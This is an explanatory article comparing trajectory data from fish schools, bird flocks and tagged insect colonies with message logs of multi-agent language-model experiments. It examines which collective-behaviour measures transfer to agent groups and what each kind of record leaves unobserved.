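# How animal movement data differ from logs of interacting AI agents, and which group measures carry over

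## The two kinds of data and the measures in question

Collective behaviour is the field of biology that studies animals moving or deciding together, such as flocks of birds, schools of fish and swarms of locusts. Its main data are trajectories, the recorded positions of each animal over time, from which biologists compute velocity and direction. Over several decades, biologists and physicists have developed many statistics for trajectories. Some describe how ordered a group is, and others estimate how far a disturbance spreads through it or which animal follows which.

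In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to groups of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that send each other text and work on a shared question. The stored record of a group's prompts, messages, tool calls and outputs is called a message log. Nothing in the log has a position or a velocity. A formula written for fish will often still return a number when applied to votes or texts, but whether that number means the same thing depends on the assumptions about animals behind the formula.

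Two datasets, both the subject of papers in 2026, make the contrast concrete.

### Five tetras at 500 frames a second

The rummy-nose tetra is a small freshwater fish that swims in bursts and coasts in between. In *The sensory basis of schooling by intermittent swimming in the rummy-nose tetra*, McKee, Soto and colleagues (2020) filmed groups of five to find out which senses the fish use to school. They varied the light, and in some fish they used an antibiotic to impair the lateral line, the organ that senses water flow. They released about 5 GB of data with the scripts for analysing it. In *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion*, Salahshour (2026) reused these recordings to test whether the fish turn to match their neighbours' directions or respond only to where the neighbours are. His main analysis uses 74 trials, recorded on ten days at 500 frames a second.

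Each row of such data describes one fish in one frame. It gives the trial, the time, which of the five fish it is, and the positions of landmarks on its body. The landmarks show the fish's heading, the direction its body faces, which can differ from its direction of travel. Most tracking studies follow only the centre of the body and take the heading from its displacement between frames, which makes the two directions identical by construction. In the 500-Hz recordings they are separate, and Salahshour reports that they differ by a circular spread of 19°.

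The fish data are sampled by clock time, with a new row for every fish every two milliseconds, whether or not anything happens, so the tank yields 2,500 rows a second. Most rows are almost identical to the one before. One estimate in the paper uses 70,029 observations, but its error bars come from leaving out one of the ten recording days at a time, because Salahshour treats the day as the independent unit.

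The positions and body angles are measurements. Speed and turning rate are calculated from them by subtracting values a chosen interval apart. Salahshour tries intervals of 0.02 and 0.10 seconds, or 10 and 50 frames. The data don't record the influence of one fish on another, so he has to infer it from a regression.

### How a language-model agent produces a message

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The output is a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Predicting the next token is a simple task, as Ferrer, Muñoz-Jordán and colleagues (2026)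 note in *Generating consensus and dissent on massive discussion platforms with a semantic-vector model*, and this simplicity allows engineers to train models with hundreds of billions of weights.

The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If token k has score z_k, its probability at temperature T is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two continuations are possible, "agree" with a score of 2 and "disagree" with a score of 1. At T = 1, the model answers "agree" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at T = 0.5, falls to 62% at T = 2, and approaches 100% as T approaches zero. So at any temperature above zero, the same model can give different answers to the same text purely because of the random draw.

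The prompt is the text that instructs the model. The context is everything the model receives in one call, including the prompt and any earlier messages the surrounding program adds. An agent is the model together with that program. Since the model's weights do not change between calls, an agent's memory is the text the program includes in the next call. Some systems also keep files or databases, but their contents have no effect until they enter the context.

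A thousand agents can be copies of one model, because a company can store one set of weights and run it a thousand times, each time with a separate context. The copies differ only in prompt, history or random sampling. The five tetras may be close relatives, but each has its own nervous system and its own past, which no experimenter wrote.

### Thirty-two agents and a matrix of links

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on more than 10,000 groups of this kind. A standard group has 32 agents and one question with two possible answers. The question is either a competition mathematics problem, with one right and one wrong answer, or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Each agent has a persona. For political statements, this is a short profile adapted from survey data on real people. For mathematics, it is the worked solution to a different problem,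 which stands in for expertise. In the main experiments, all 32 agents in a group run on the same model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B). A further test mixed 32 agents running on GPT-5.6-sol with 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A matrix J, with one row and one column per agent, determines which agents exchange messages. An entry of +1 makes two agents friendly, −1 makes them unfriendly, and 0 means they exchange nothing. The matrix is symmetric and stays the same throughout a run, which is one complete episode of one group. The sign of a link affects only the wording of the prompt. Messages from friendly agents appear under a heading that describes their senders as sources the persona tends to agree with, and messages from unfriendly agents appear under the opposite heading.

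In each round, the program gives every agent its persona, the question and the messages its neighbours sent in the previous round (there are none at round 0). It then asks five times for an answer without reasoning. The agent's opinion is the average of these answers, coded as +1 or −1, so it can take six values from −1 to +1. The sign of the average is the agent's state. A separate prompt then tells the model which side it is on and asks for a two-sentence message giving its main reason. In the next round, the new messages replace the old ones in the neighbours' contexts. An agent's context also excludes its own earlier votes. Votes are available for rounds 0 to 8.

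Each row records one agent in one round of one run. It contains the five votes, the message, the messages received, and labels for model, question, link matrix and episode. A run has 32 × 9 = 288 rows, about as many as the tetra tank yields in a ninth of a second, but runs are easy to repeat. The main analysis covers 9,600 groups, from four models, 60 questions, ten link matrices and four repetitions, which makes about 2.8 million rows. El and colleagues have released the full logs. Their one irregularity is that the program sampled a separate message for each neighbour with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma but sent all neighbours the same message with Qwen and Llama.

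Time in this dataset is a counter. Round 4 comes after round 3, and the gap between them has no length. The servers could take a second or a day over it and the log would be the same. In the standard set-up all agents also update at once, so nobody can react to anybody within a round. (The paper includes a variant in which agents reconsider at random times, on average once every two rounds.)

The researchers set the links, so these were neither measured nor inferred. The votes are measurements, but each is a random draw, and five draws give only a coarse estimate of the underlying probability. An agent equally likely to vote either way will still give five identical votes one time in sixteen. The messages carry less information than the votes, because an agent that split three to two receives the same instruction as one that voted five to zero. Its neighbours get an argument for one side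 but no direct report of the split.

The choice of questions also creates a selection effect. El and colleagues first put many candidate questions to the agents eight times each and kept those with the most varied answers, because interaction can't change anything in a group that always gives the same answer. This suits a study of interaction, but it means the opening disagreement in these logs is weak evidence of how often such agents would disagree on questions in general.

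How strongly one agent pulls on another has to be inferred, just as with the fish. In its simplest form the rule that El and colleagues fit gives the probability that agent i's next state is +1 as

σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i),

where s_j is the state of agent j, β is the strength of social influence, g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β = 1 and no leaning, an agent with three friendly neighbours at +1 and one at −1 comes out at σ(2), a probability of 0.88. The version that predicts best has separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly links. When the paper speaks of "temperature" it means the noise in this fitted rule, and a reader should not confuse it with the sampling temperature of the language model. The algebra is the same in both cases (divide a score by T, then exponentiate), but one describes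 the choice of a token and the other a statistical summary of how agents change sides.

### The measures and their inputs

An order parameter is a single number that describes how ordered a group is, near 0 for disorder and near 1 for full order. For moving animals the usual one is polarization, which Swanson (2026) puts in words as the similarity in heading among the members of a school. If v_i is the velocity of animal i and N the number of animals,

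P = |(1/N) Σ_i v_i / |v_i||.

Dividing each velocity by its own length gives an arrow of length one, which removes speed and keeps direction. P is the length of the average of these arrows. If three animals head north and one heads east, then with east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the arrows are (0, 1) three times and (1, 0) once. Their average is (0.25, 0.75), so P = √(0.0625 + 0.5625) ≈ 0.79. If two animals headed north and two south, P would be 0.

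In a small group, polarization can be well above zero by chance. The average of N arrows pointing in random directions has a typical length of about 0.89/√N, which is 0.05 for 300 fish but 0.4 for five, so a polarization of 0.4 in the tetra tank is no evidence of order.

The term "polarization" can mislead here because El and colleagues use it in its political sense, for a group of committed agents split into opposing camps. A school with P = 1 matches what they call consensus. Their corresponding order parameter is the net opinion, the average of the members' choices coded as +1 and −1.

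Polarization does not detect rotation, a common kind of order. If four fish at the compass points of a circle all swim clockwise, their directions cancel and P = 0, although the group is ordered. The rotation order parameter measures this kind of order. For each fish, one takes the cross product of the unit vector from the group's centre to the fish with the fish's direction. This is ±1 when the fish swims at right angles to that vector and 0 when it swims along it. The parameter is the absolute value of the average over the group, which is 1 for the four circling fish.

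In *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013) used these two numbers to sort the behaviour of golden shiners in groups of 30 to 300. They called a school polarized when P was above 0.65 and rotation below 0.35, milling when rotation was above 0.65 and P below 0.35, and a swarm when both were below 0.35. They counted everything else as transitional. Groups of 30 spent 57% of their time polarized and 3% milling, while groups of 300 spent 5% and 45%. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* reports that three fish are enough to show all three states.

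Susceptibility measures how much a group's order fluctuates, which an average over time does not show. It is the variance of the order parameter over time, multiplied by N. It is higher for a school that keeps breaking up and re-forming than for one that stays near P = 0.9. El and colleagues compute the same quantity from the size of the net opinion in simulations of their fitted rule.

Correlation length measures how far apart animals can be and still depart from the group's average motion in similar ways. To compute it, one first subtracts the group's mean velocity from each animal's velocity. C(r) is the average scalar product of these departures over all pairs at distance r, and researchers commonly define the correlation length as the distance at which C(r) first falls to zero. In the example with four animals, using directions in place of velocities, each northbound animal departs from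 the mean by (−0.25, 0.25) and the eastbound one by (0.75, −0.75). The scalar product is positive for two northbound animals and negative for a northbound and the eastbound one. Whether similarity fades with distance then depends entirely on the animals' positions, which do not affect polarization.

The measures so far describe the group, while neighbour rules are an attempt to describe what the individual does. The traditional rules are avoidance at close range, alignment, and attraction from further away, which *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish* calls the "three-A rules". Modellers first wrote such rules by hand and later estimated them from trajectories. Salahshour's version fits a fish's turning rate using three groups of predictors. The first captures turning towards or away from each neighbour, and depends on the angle between the fish's heading and the line to that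 neighbour. The second captures alignment, and depends on the difference between the two fishes' headings. The third accounts for the tank. He then repeats the fit with each fish's neighbours replaced by fish from a different trial. This is a null model, a version of the data built to exclude the effect being tested. The replacements cannot have influenced the fish, so only what the real neighbours explain beyond what the replacements explain can count as social. The approach has critics within biology. Salahshour and Couzin (2026), for example, object in *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* that rule-based models treat heading as the basic variable when it is the outcome of a computation in the animal's brain.

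Two more measures use timing to estimate who influences whom. Lagged correlation compares animal a's direction now with animal b's direction a moment later, for a range of delays. If the match is best at a delay of 0.2 seconds, b tends to do what a did 0.2 seconds before, and researchers say that b follows a. Peterson, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a related approach in *The Lateral Line Facilitates Rapid Responses in Accelerating Fish Schools*, looking for similarity over time in the speeds and headings of tetras in schools of 60. The tetras were filmed at 500 Hz, so the delay can be any multiple of two milliseconds. In the logs of El and colleagues, the delay is a whole number of rounds, and only a delay of one round can reflect direct influence, because older messages are no longer in the context.

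Transfer entropy addresses a weakness of lagged correlation, which is that b may have been about to make the same move anyway. It measures how much a's past improves the prediction of b's next state beyond what b's own past already provides:

TE(a→b) = Σ p(b′, b, a) log₂ [ p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b) ].

Here a and b are the current states, b′ is the next state of b, and the sum runs over all combinations. If a flips a fair coin at every step and b copies the result one step later, the transfer entropy from a to b is one bit, and from b to a it is zero. If b always repeats its current state, the transfer entropy from a to b is zero whatever a does. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling* used an information-theoretic method to characterize information flow in five species of rainbowfish, from slow, loose shoals to fast, polarized schools.

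The probabilities in the formula have to come from data. For two agents with binary states, the formula needs probabilities for eight combinations, but one run from El and colleagues has only eight transitions. Calculating transfer entropies from these logs therefore requires pooling runs, which assumes that the runs are alike.

| Measure | Input from each member | Positions needed? | Time needed |
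|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | A direction | No | One instant |
| Rotation | A direction and a position | Yes | One instant |
| Susceptibility | A direction, repeatedly | No | Many instants |
| Correlation length | A velocity and a position | Yes | One instant, usually averaged over many |
| Neighbour rules | Position, heading and turning rate | Yes | An interval short enough to define turning |
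| Lagged correlation | A series of directions or speeds | No | A regular series |
| Transfer entropy | A series of states | No | A series long enough to estimate probabilities |

### Four questions for each measure

Rotation and correlation length depend on physical space. A group of AI agents has no centre to rotate about and no distances in metres, so these measures cannot carry over without substitutes for both. Polarization requires only directions, but a text has no obvious direction, as Ferrer and colleagues note when they contrast texts with flocks. They turn each answer into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. This gives each answer a direction of sorts, though what the average of those directions means is a separate question.

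Whether a group measure carries over depends partly on whether it needs continuous time. A turning rate, for example, assumes that the animal was moving between two frames and that a faster camera would have recorded the movement. Agents that update in synchronous rounds have no intermediate opinions to record between rounds.

The assumptions of independent members and an evolved purpose are harder to spot, because they appear in none of the formulas and enter only when somebody interprets the result. Tunstrøm and colleagues raise the problem of independence for fish, where a group-level pattern may come from interaction or from every animal responding to the same external factor. Such a common cause has to be ruled out in a tank, but 32 agents running on one set of weights have one from the start, so they could agree at round 0, before any of them has received a message.

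Biologists refer to purpose when they explain why a pattern exists. Tunstrøm and colleagues write that the function of milling is unknown, but that it keeps the group in one place while neighbouring fish stay aligned, which might help them pass on information. They add that a disordered swarm may be more exposed to predators. Both suggestions make sense for animals whose ancestors' survival depended on how they grouped. The agents in El and colleagues' study have no such ancestry, and they send each other two-sentence arguments because they are prompted to.

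## What tracking leaves unobserved in animal groups

The positions and headings that biologists analyse are estimates. Software finds the animals in each video frame, links each one to its image in the next frame and smooths the resulting path. It then calculates velocity, and usually heading, from that path. Biologists fit interaction rules to these estimates, so an error from an earlier step can look like social behaviour.

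### From video to tracks

*GReTA* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm for tracking starlings in flocks and midges in swarms, filmed with three synchronized cameras. It describes two difficulties. If animals move further between frames than the distance that separates them, software can't tell which is which, but a faster camera solves this. Occlusion, when one bird passes in front of another and the camera records a single blob, is harder to solve because a faster camera only records more frames of the blob.

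When two birds overlap in a camera's view, software that links each image to only one in the next frame will end one of their tracks. This has little effect on an estimate of the flock's average velocity. But if several tracks break at the same moment, those birds are missing from that frame's data, and Attanasi and colleagues warn that their absence can bias the inferred interaction. A regression could then attribute a bird's turn to a more distant neighbour because the nearer one is missing. A track that starts on one bird and ends on another is worse, because no animal followed that path.

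GReTA keeps alternative paths for longer before choosing among them. When birds A and B overlap in one camera's view, it builds all four paths through the blob (A to A, B to B, A to B and B to A) and keeps the ones that agree best with the other cameras. The number of paths per camera grows as N e^(αT), where N is the number of animals, T the number of frames and α a measure of how often animals overlap. Reported values of α range from 0.001 to 0.2. At α = 0.02, a recording of 500 frames has about 22,000 candidate paths per animal, so the algorithm solves short stretches first and then joins them.

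In a simulated flock of 1,024 birds over 1,000 frames, the tracking algorithm got 97.8% of positions right. But only 86.9% of the birds had a track that was correct for at least 90% of the frames, and an analysis of who follows whom depends on whole tracks. The true tracks of real flocks are unknown, so only track length could be reported for them. In a flock of about 381 birds, 72% of tracks lasted more than 90% of the recording, compared with 99% in a flock of about 120.

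A long track may still confuse one animal with another. On a public benchmark with sparsely spaced animals, two earlier methods followed over 95% of the animals for most of the recording, while GReTA followed 83%. But the earlier methods swapped identities 97 and 126 times, compared with nine times for GReTA. Its designers preferred short correct tracks to long incorrect ones, accepting more missing group members in return for fewer false ones.

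Laboratory tracking has improved. The program idtracker.ai recognizes each animal by its appearance, so a mistake made when animals cross need not carry over to the rest of the video. *New idtracker.ai rethinks multi-animal tracking as a representation learning problem* (Torrents, Costa and de Polavieja, 2026) reports an average identity score of 99.92% on 33 videos of flies, zebrafish and mice, or 99.82% with crossings included. The original version averaged 98.39% without crossings and scored 70% on one video of 100 flies. During a crossing, the program still has to calculate positions from the identities just before and after it. Field video is harder to track. The tracker in *Zero-Shot Multi-Animal Tracking in the Wild* (2025) errs mainly by failing to detect animals, and its tracks occasionally switch to a similar-looking animal when the original one is hidden.

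A score averaged over a whole video can hide when tracking errors occur. Takahashi and Azechi (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis*, note that tracking is often least reliable during close contact, which is when much of the social behaviour happens. A single identity swap can make it look as if the wrong animal approached the other. The error rate may also differ between experimental groups. If a drug makes fish huddle, it probably also makes their tracks less accurate, so a comparison with untreated fish mixes the drug's effect on behaviour with its effect on tracking.

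### From positions to velocities

Even when a track stays on the right animal, its positions are slightly off, and calculating a speed magnifies the error. Suppose each coordinate of a fish has an independent random error of about 0.1 mm. At 500 frames a second, a speed calculated from two successive frames is typically off by 0.1 × √2 / 0.002 ≈ 71 mm/s. An acceleration calculated from three frames is typically off by 0.1 × √6 / 0.002² ≈ 61,000 mm/s², about six times the acceleration due to gravity.

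Position errors bias the fitted rule even when averaged over many frames. The same faulty position enters both the animal's calculated movement and its calculated distance from whatever it is responding to, so the errors in the two are correlated. *Selection rules for the harmonic spectroscopy of animal decisions* (2026) reports that this bias is proportional to s²/δt, where s is the position error and δt is the time between samples. Doubling the frame rate therefore doubles the bias if the position error stays the same.

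That paper proposes fitting the rule to how often an animal is found in each place, which requires no velocities. This gave similar results to the usual approach for flies near a fixed cue, but it is less promising for groups. The fit would detect attraction using a statistic that Salahshour shows averages to zero in a steady group of interchangeable animals moving at constant speed, even when the attraction is strong.

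So most researchers smooth the tracks or calculate velocities over longer intervals, both of which blur the timing. Filling gaps also loses timing information, because a straight line drawn across a half-second gap removes any turn the fish made during it. Takahashi and Azechi note that estimates of interaction rules, and of which animal's movement predicts another's, depend on this timing.

A model may still predict movement accurately when noise in the data has distorted its estimate of the interaction. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026) tested a method by adding increasing noise to data with a known interaction. At 10% noise, the method still predicted trajectories accurately well beyond the period it was fitted to, but the estimated interaction differed from the true one, mainly where there were few observations.

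### How alignment can appear without an alignment rule

Salahshour studied the error that arises when heading is calculated from displacement. He simulated animals that turn only in response to their neighbours' positions, then fitted a regression to the same trajectories twice, first using true body orientation and then using the direction of movement between recorded positions. Because the animals ignored their neighbours' headings, the share of the fitted social signal attributed to those headings should have been zero. Across nine simulated conditions, it was at most 0.085% with true orientation and up to 9% with reconstructed heading. The simulated bodies could slip sideways and their movement could lag behind a turn, so they did not always travel in the direction they faced. This was enough to produce an apparent response to neighbours' headings, and the sign of that response changed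 with distance.

Measuring body orientation directly does not always help. In a separate simulation with strong interactions and a polarization of 0.995, the spurious share reached 4% even with true orientation. When all the animals face almost the same way, the predictors for a neighbour's position and heading become nearly interchangeable, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. They are easier to separate in a disordered group, but such a group has little social turning to explain.

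Apparent alignment can also arise with perfect measurements, if the animal perceives its neighbours with a delay. A fish that swims towards where its neighbour was a moment ago will turn by an amount that depends on how the neighbour has moved since. Its turning therefore depends on the neighbour's direction of travel, although it responds only to position. Let K(r) be how strongly the fish turns towards a neighbour at distance r, τ the delay, v the neighbour's speed and η a constant for how readily the fish turns. For fish that swim the way they face, and averaged over the directions in which the neighbour might lie, the apparent strength of alignment is

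g(r) = −(η τ v / 2r) · d[r K(r)]/dr.

A positive g looks like turning to match the neighbour's heading, and a negative g like turning away from it. If attraction fades with distance as K(r) = e^(−r/ξ), where ξ sets its range, the derivative is e^(−r/ξ)(1 − r/ξ). The fish will then seem to anti-align with neighbours closer than ξ and align with those further away. In simulated pairs with ξ = 2, the measured coefficient crossed zero at a distance of 1.95.

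A delay should be detectable, because it adds two corrections to the fish's turning, one for the neighbour's changing distance and one for its changing direction. The attraction profile fixes the ratio between them, whereas a true alignment rule need not produce that ratio. Salahshour tested this on a different set of tetra recordings, made at 25 frames a second, and the fitted values did not match the predicted ratio. But simulated animals whose corrections had exactly that ratio also failed to match it when he measured them over intervals of 0.08 seconds, as in the recordings. The test therefore can't rule out delay.

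A neighbour's body shape could also explain alignment. A fish looks wider from the side than from behind, so an animal that responds to the size of its neighbour's image will respond differently as the neighbour turns, without judging which way the neighbour faces. Salahshour's simulated groups formed polarized bands and mills without any heading rule. High polarization is therefore weak evidence that group members match each other's headings.

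### Borrowed neighbours and the width of a turn

Salahshour tests whether real animals respond to their neighbours' headings by adding those headings to a regression that already includes the neighbours' positions, then measuring how much more of the variation in turning it explains. A gain alone is not enough evidence of a response, because extra predictors nearly always improve a fit a little and all the fish in a tank turn at the same walls.

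His null model, with neighbours borrowed from another trial, provides the comparison. The borrowed neighbours come from the same recording day where possible, and he repeats their tracks if they are too short. If B stands for the position predictors, H for the heading predictors, Z for the tank and R² for the share of turning variance explained, then the heading excess is

[R²(B, H, Z) − R²(B, Z)] with real neighbours − [R²(B, H, Z) − R²(B, Z)] with borrowed neighbours.

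The same comparison is possible for AI agents, using messages borrowed from another run, but it has limits in both settings. A shadow that startles all five fish in one trial would be missing from the borrowed tracks, so their joint turn would add to the excess and be mistaken for a social effect. The comparison also does not control for delay or image shape, because both depend on the real neighbours.

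In the 500-Hz tetra recordings, the positions and headings of real neighbours together explain 0.26% more of the variation in turning than those of borrowed neighbours. The evidence for this small difference depends on the resampling method. Leaving out one recording day at a time gives p = 0.022, but resampling both days and trials gives an interval for the difference that includes zero.

Whether headings contribute anything on their own depends on how one measures a turn. A centred window of 0.10 seconds compares the fish's heading 0.05 seconds before the observation with its heading 0.05 seconds after. A forward window starts at the observation and ends 0.10 seconds later. Salahshour finds no heading excess with centred windows. With the forward window, the same observations give an excess of 0.24% of turning variance (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%). This result is sensitive to how he smooths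 the tracks, and the excess is not distinguishable from zero when the forward window is shortened to 0.02 seconds.

Half of the centred window covers turning that happened before the fish could react to what the frame shows. A forward window avoids this, but in simulations with a known alignment rule, longer forward windows exaggerated the alignment and understated the response to position. I would not treat either window as the default without testing it on animals whose rule is known.

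Walking pigeons fitted with motion-capture markers allow a direct comparison of body direction and travel direction. In groups of five, Salahshour finds that headings account for 0.055 of the explained social variance when measured by body direction and 0.218 when measured by travel direction. The birds and observations are the same, but the turning being explained also changes, from a turn of the body to a turn in the path. With travel direction, headings explain less variance, but the total social effect shrinks proportionally more, so the larger share does not indicate a stronger response to headings.

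Salahshour also ran the whole procedure on simulated animals with added alignment of known strength. With centred windows, the fish procedure did not detect stronger alignment more reliably than weaker alignment. The pigeon procedure missed even the strongest alignment in almost every repetition when he held the birds at their recorded positions, and detected it in roughly a fifth to a half of repetitions when they moved with their simulated headings. Animals with no alignment rule could also show a positive heading excess. So neither the positive result in the tetras nor the absence of one in the pigeons shows whether these animals match headings.

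*Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) describes a different method, which aims to separate alignment from attraction and repulsion. According to the paper, earlier methods could confuse them. The paper's method recovers the right pattern from simulated fish that have all three. This is a useful check, but those fish follow the kind of rule the method assumes. The check does not cover fish that have no alignment rule and see their neighbours' movements after a delay.

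### What a good prediction measures

The wrong family of rules can also fit well. Eriksson, Nilsson Jacobi and colleagues (2009), in *Determining interaction rules in animal swarms*, simulated 200 animals under two alternative rules, in which each animal responded either to all neighbours within a fixed radius or to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away. When the researchers fitted only the rule they had not used, its coefficients were significantly different from zero, so anyone testing that rule alone would have accepted it. Fitting both rules together identified the right one. This method works only if the true rule is among those fitted, and nobody knows whether it is for real animals.

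Accuracy in predicting the next movement is a poor way to choose between rules, as Gutleb (2026) shows in *Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories*. He simulated groups with a known social force and gave each animal an additional drive of its own, such as bursts and coasts, which was on average stronger than the social force. Models that could use an animal's past acceleration predicted its next acceleration several times better than models that could not. But they estimated the social force less accurately, with larger errors than if they had assumed no social force at all. An animal's past movement helps predict its next movement, but it is also correlated with its neighbours' movement, so a model can wrongly attribute part of the neighbours' influence to the animal's own past. Next-step accuracy therefore mostly reflects self-propulsion and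 noise.

The social part is small in the tracked fish. Gutleb fitted his own model to groups of 60 to 100 zebrafish and 10 to 151 golden shiners, then tested it on videos or trials he had left out of the fitting.

| Variation in acceleration explained | Fish's own motion only | With neighbours added |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Zebrafish, three frames skipped | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Golden shiners | 9.4% | 11.0% |
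| Golden shiners, three frames skipped | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Skipping frames widens the gap between the past movement the model uses and the movement it predicts. The fish's own motion then explains much less of the predicted movement, while the gain from including neighbours changes little. That gain is positive in every zebrafish video and every shiner trial, but a larger gain does not necessarily mean a better interaction rule. SocialNet, a neural network that Gutleb used for comparison, gained more from neighbours in zebrafish than his model did. But its model of the fish's own motion was much weaker, and the neighbour terms can absorb whatever that part misses.

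Gutleb's model separates the influence of single neighbours from that of combinations. Its three-body term is the effect two neighbours have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Adding this term improved prediction in every trial with golden shiners. The term is small where neighbours are sparse, but as they become denser it increasingly opposes the sum of the pairwise responses, so the total response stops growing. In a model with only pairwise forces, each extra neighbour would keep adding to the pull. The term describes this levelling-off but doesn't explain it. Gutleb mentions that animals may attend to only a few neighbours, or that nearer fish may block the view of others, and either could be the reason.

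He recommends several checks instead of a single accuracy score, including prediction from frames that do not overlap with the target, the gain from adding interactions, and agreement between rules fitted to separate halves of the data. Comparing the halves can reveal an unreliable rule. With 1,000 samples in each half, the two rules that SocialNet learned differed by more than their own size. Agreement between the halves is weaker evidence, because both will share any bias that runs through the whole recording.

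### Colonies in which every member carries a tag

Missing animals and swapped identities are faults of particular recordings and do not affect all animal tracking data. Researchers who study social insects have removed many of these faults by gluing a small barcode to every member of a colony.

In *Tracking Individuals Shows Spatial Fidelity Is a Key Regulator of Ant Social Organization*, Mersch, Crespi and Keller (2013) tracked six colonies of the ant *Camponotus fellah*, each with 122 to 192 workers. For 41 days they recorded the ants' positions and orientations twice a second, in the nest and in a separate foraging chamber. They collected 2.4 billion positions. Recording every worker every time would have produced more than five billion, and some of the missing positions are from ants that died or lost their tags.

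Mersch and colleagues inferred the 9.4 million interactions in the dataset, counting one whenever the front end of one ant lay inside a trapezoid representing another ant's body. This rule doesn't establish whether the ants exchanged anything. The workers fell into three groups, roughly nurses, cleaners and foragers, and interacted mostly within their own group. To see whether this reflected a preference, the researchers calculated how often ants would meet given only where each group spent its time. The predicted rates did not differ significantly from the observed ones (p = 0.23), so location alone could account for the pattern. The researchers also estimated that information from one ant could reach up to 89% of the colony within an hour, but this is a maximum because it assumes that every contact passes the information on.

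In *Social networks predict the life and death of honey bees*, Wild, Dormagen and colleagues (2021) tracked 1,920 tagged honeybees at three frames a second for 25 days, regularly replacing the comb so that no unmarked bees could emerge. The system detected each bee about 127,500 times a day on average, or in roughly half of the day's 259,200 frames. They calculated a "network age" from each bee's contacts. This predicted where in the nest she spent her time about twice as well as her age in days did (scores of 0.68 and 0.34 on their measure of fit).

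They then repeated the analysis as if they had tagged fewer bees. With 5% of the colony the score was still 0.65, and with 1% it was 0.52. Missing members therefore don't greatly hinder estimating a bee's role from her contacts over a day. They would matter far more in a study of which neighbour set off a particular turn.

Such complete records depend on how the researchers build the nest. In *Automated monitoring of honey bees with barcodes and artificial intelligence*, up to 1,370 bees lived between a honeycomb and a pane of glass, in a gap only deep enough for one layer of bees, so they could not cover each other's barcodes. Other records are less complete than the number of tagged bees suggests. In *Behavioral variation across the days and lives of honey bees*, researchers tagged 5,343 bees, but the hive had started with 2,000 unmarked workers. *Tracking All Members of a Honey Bee Colony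 Over Their Lifetime* (Boenisch, Rosemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that even tagged bees are hard to identify consistently over time, because software sometimes misses or misreads a marker. *BeeWhere* (2026) adds that tags get dirty or fall off, and do not show a bee's posture.

### Distinct observability problems

"Partially observed" can refer to any of the following problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

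- Missing members: some animals are absent from some or all frames. If a few birds drop out of a large flock at random, its polarization barely changes, but a fitted rule may credit the wrong neighbour. Tags and additional cameras help.
- Wrong identity: the position is right but the label belongs to another animal. Swapping two labels leaves polarization, rotation and correlation length unchanged at that instant. It can ruin lagged correlation and transfer entropy, which need each animal's own history.
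- Wrong variable: the data contain a substitute for the quantity of interest, such as direction of travel for body heading, or overlapping outlines for an exchange between ants. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without making it right.
- Unknown perception: a track does not show which neighbours an animal noticed or how late it noticed them. Finding out takes experiments that control what the animal sees, or recordings from its nervous system.
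- Unknown rule: the true rule may not be among the candidates. Perfect tracks of every animal would still leave this problem in place.

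## What message logs record and what they miss

Most tracking errors arise when software turns video into paths. A message log doesn't need this step, because the program that runs the agents also labels them, delivers their messages and writes the log. In a controlled experiment, this prevents missing members and swapped identities. The log also records the exact text each agent received, whereas video cannot show exactly what a fish perceived. Researchers still do not know the rule by which an agent turns that text into an answer, and logs have other gaps.

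### One exchange, field by field

Suppose agent 7 sends a message to agent 12 in round 3 of one of the 32-agent runs by El and colleagues.

The sender is known with certainty because the program called the model on behalf of agent 7 and stored the result under that number. Without the label, the sender would be hard to identify from the text, since all 32 agents run on the same weights. A complete run has 288 rows, so a missing entry is easy to notice.

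The link matrix shows that agent 12 was a receiver, and the round number gives the order of events, so a message from round 3 cannot have affected any vote in that round. Timestamps are less reliable when agents act at different times, because a message with an earlier timestamp may still have arrived after the other agent's call began. The stored prompt shows whether that call included the message.

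The prompt is the most important part of the log for the comparison with animals. A text agent receives only its context, so the full prompt is a complete record of the stimulus. The log also records the agent's output exactly, whereas animal tracking data contain position errors that later calculations can magnify.

El and colleagues' agents do not use tools, but many others do. A tool call is the model's written request for the program to run a search, execute a command or read a file. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes logging software that writes one entry when an agent's function starts and another when it finishes or fails. Each entry has a unique identifier, the time, the agent's name and two codes that link it to the larger task. The first entry also gives the function's name and a summary of its inputs, and the second adds the duration and a summary of the result.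 A separate entry covers access to websites, databases and files. Summaries save space, but if the full result enters the agent's context, a log with only the summary does not contain the exact stimulus.

### Gaps in laboratory logs

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It reports that current systems record a single agent's model calls, tool use, inputs and results in detail, but are less consistent in recording how agents are connected. To show those connections, a log must preserve which output became which input, as well as the activity at both ends of an exchange. Missing links are a serious problem for anyone studying groups, because researchers can only guess at them later if the system did not save the evidence during the run.

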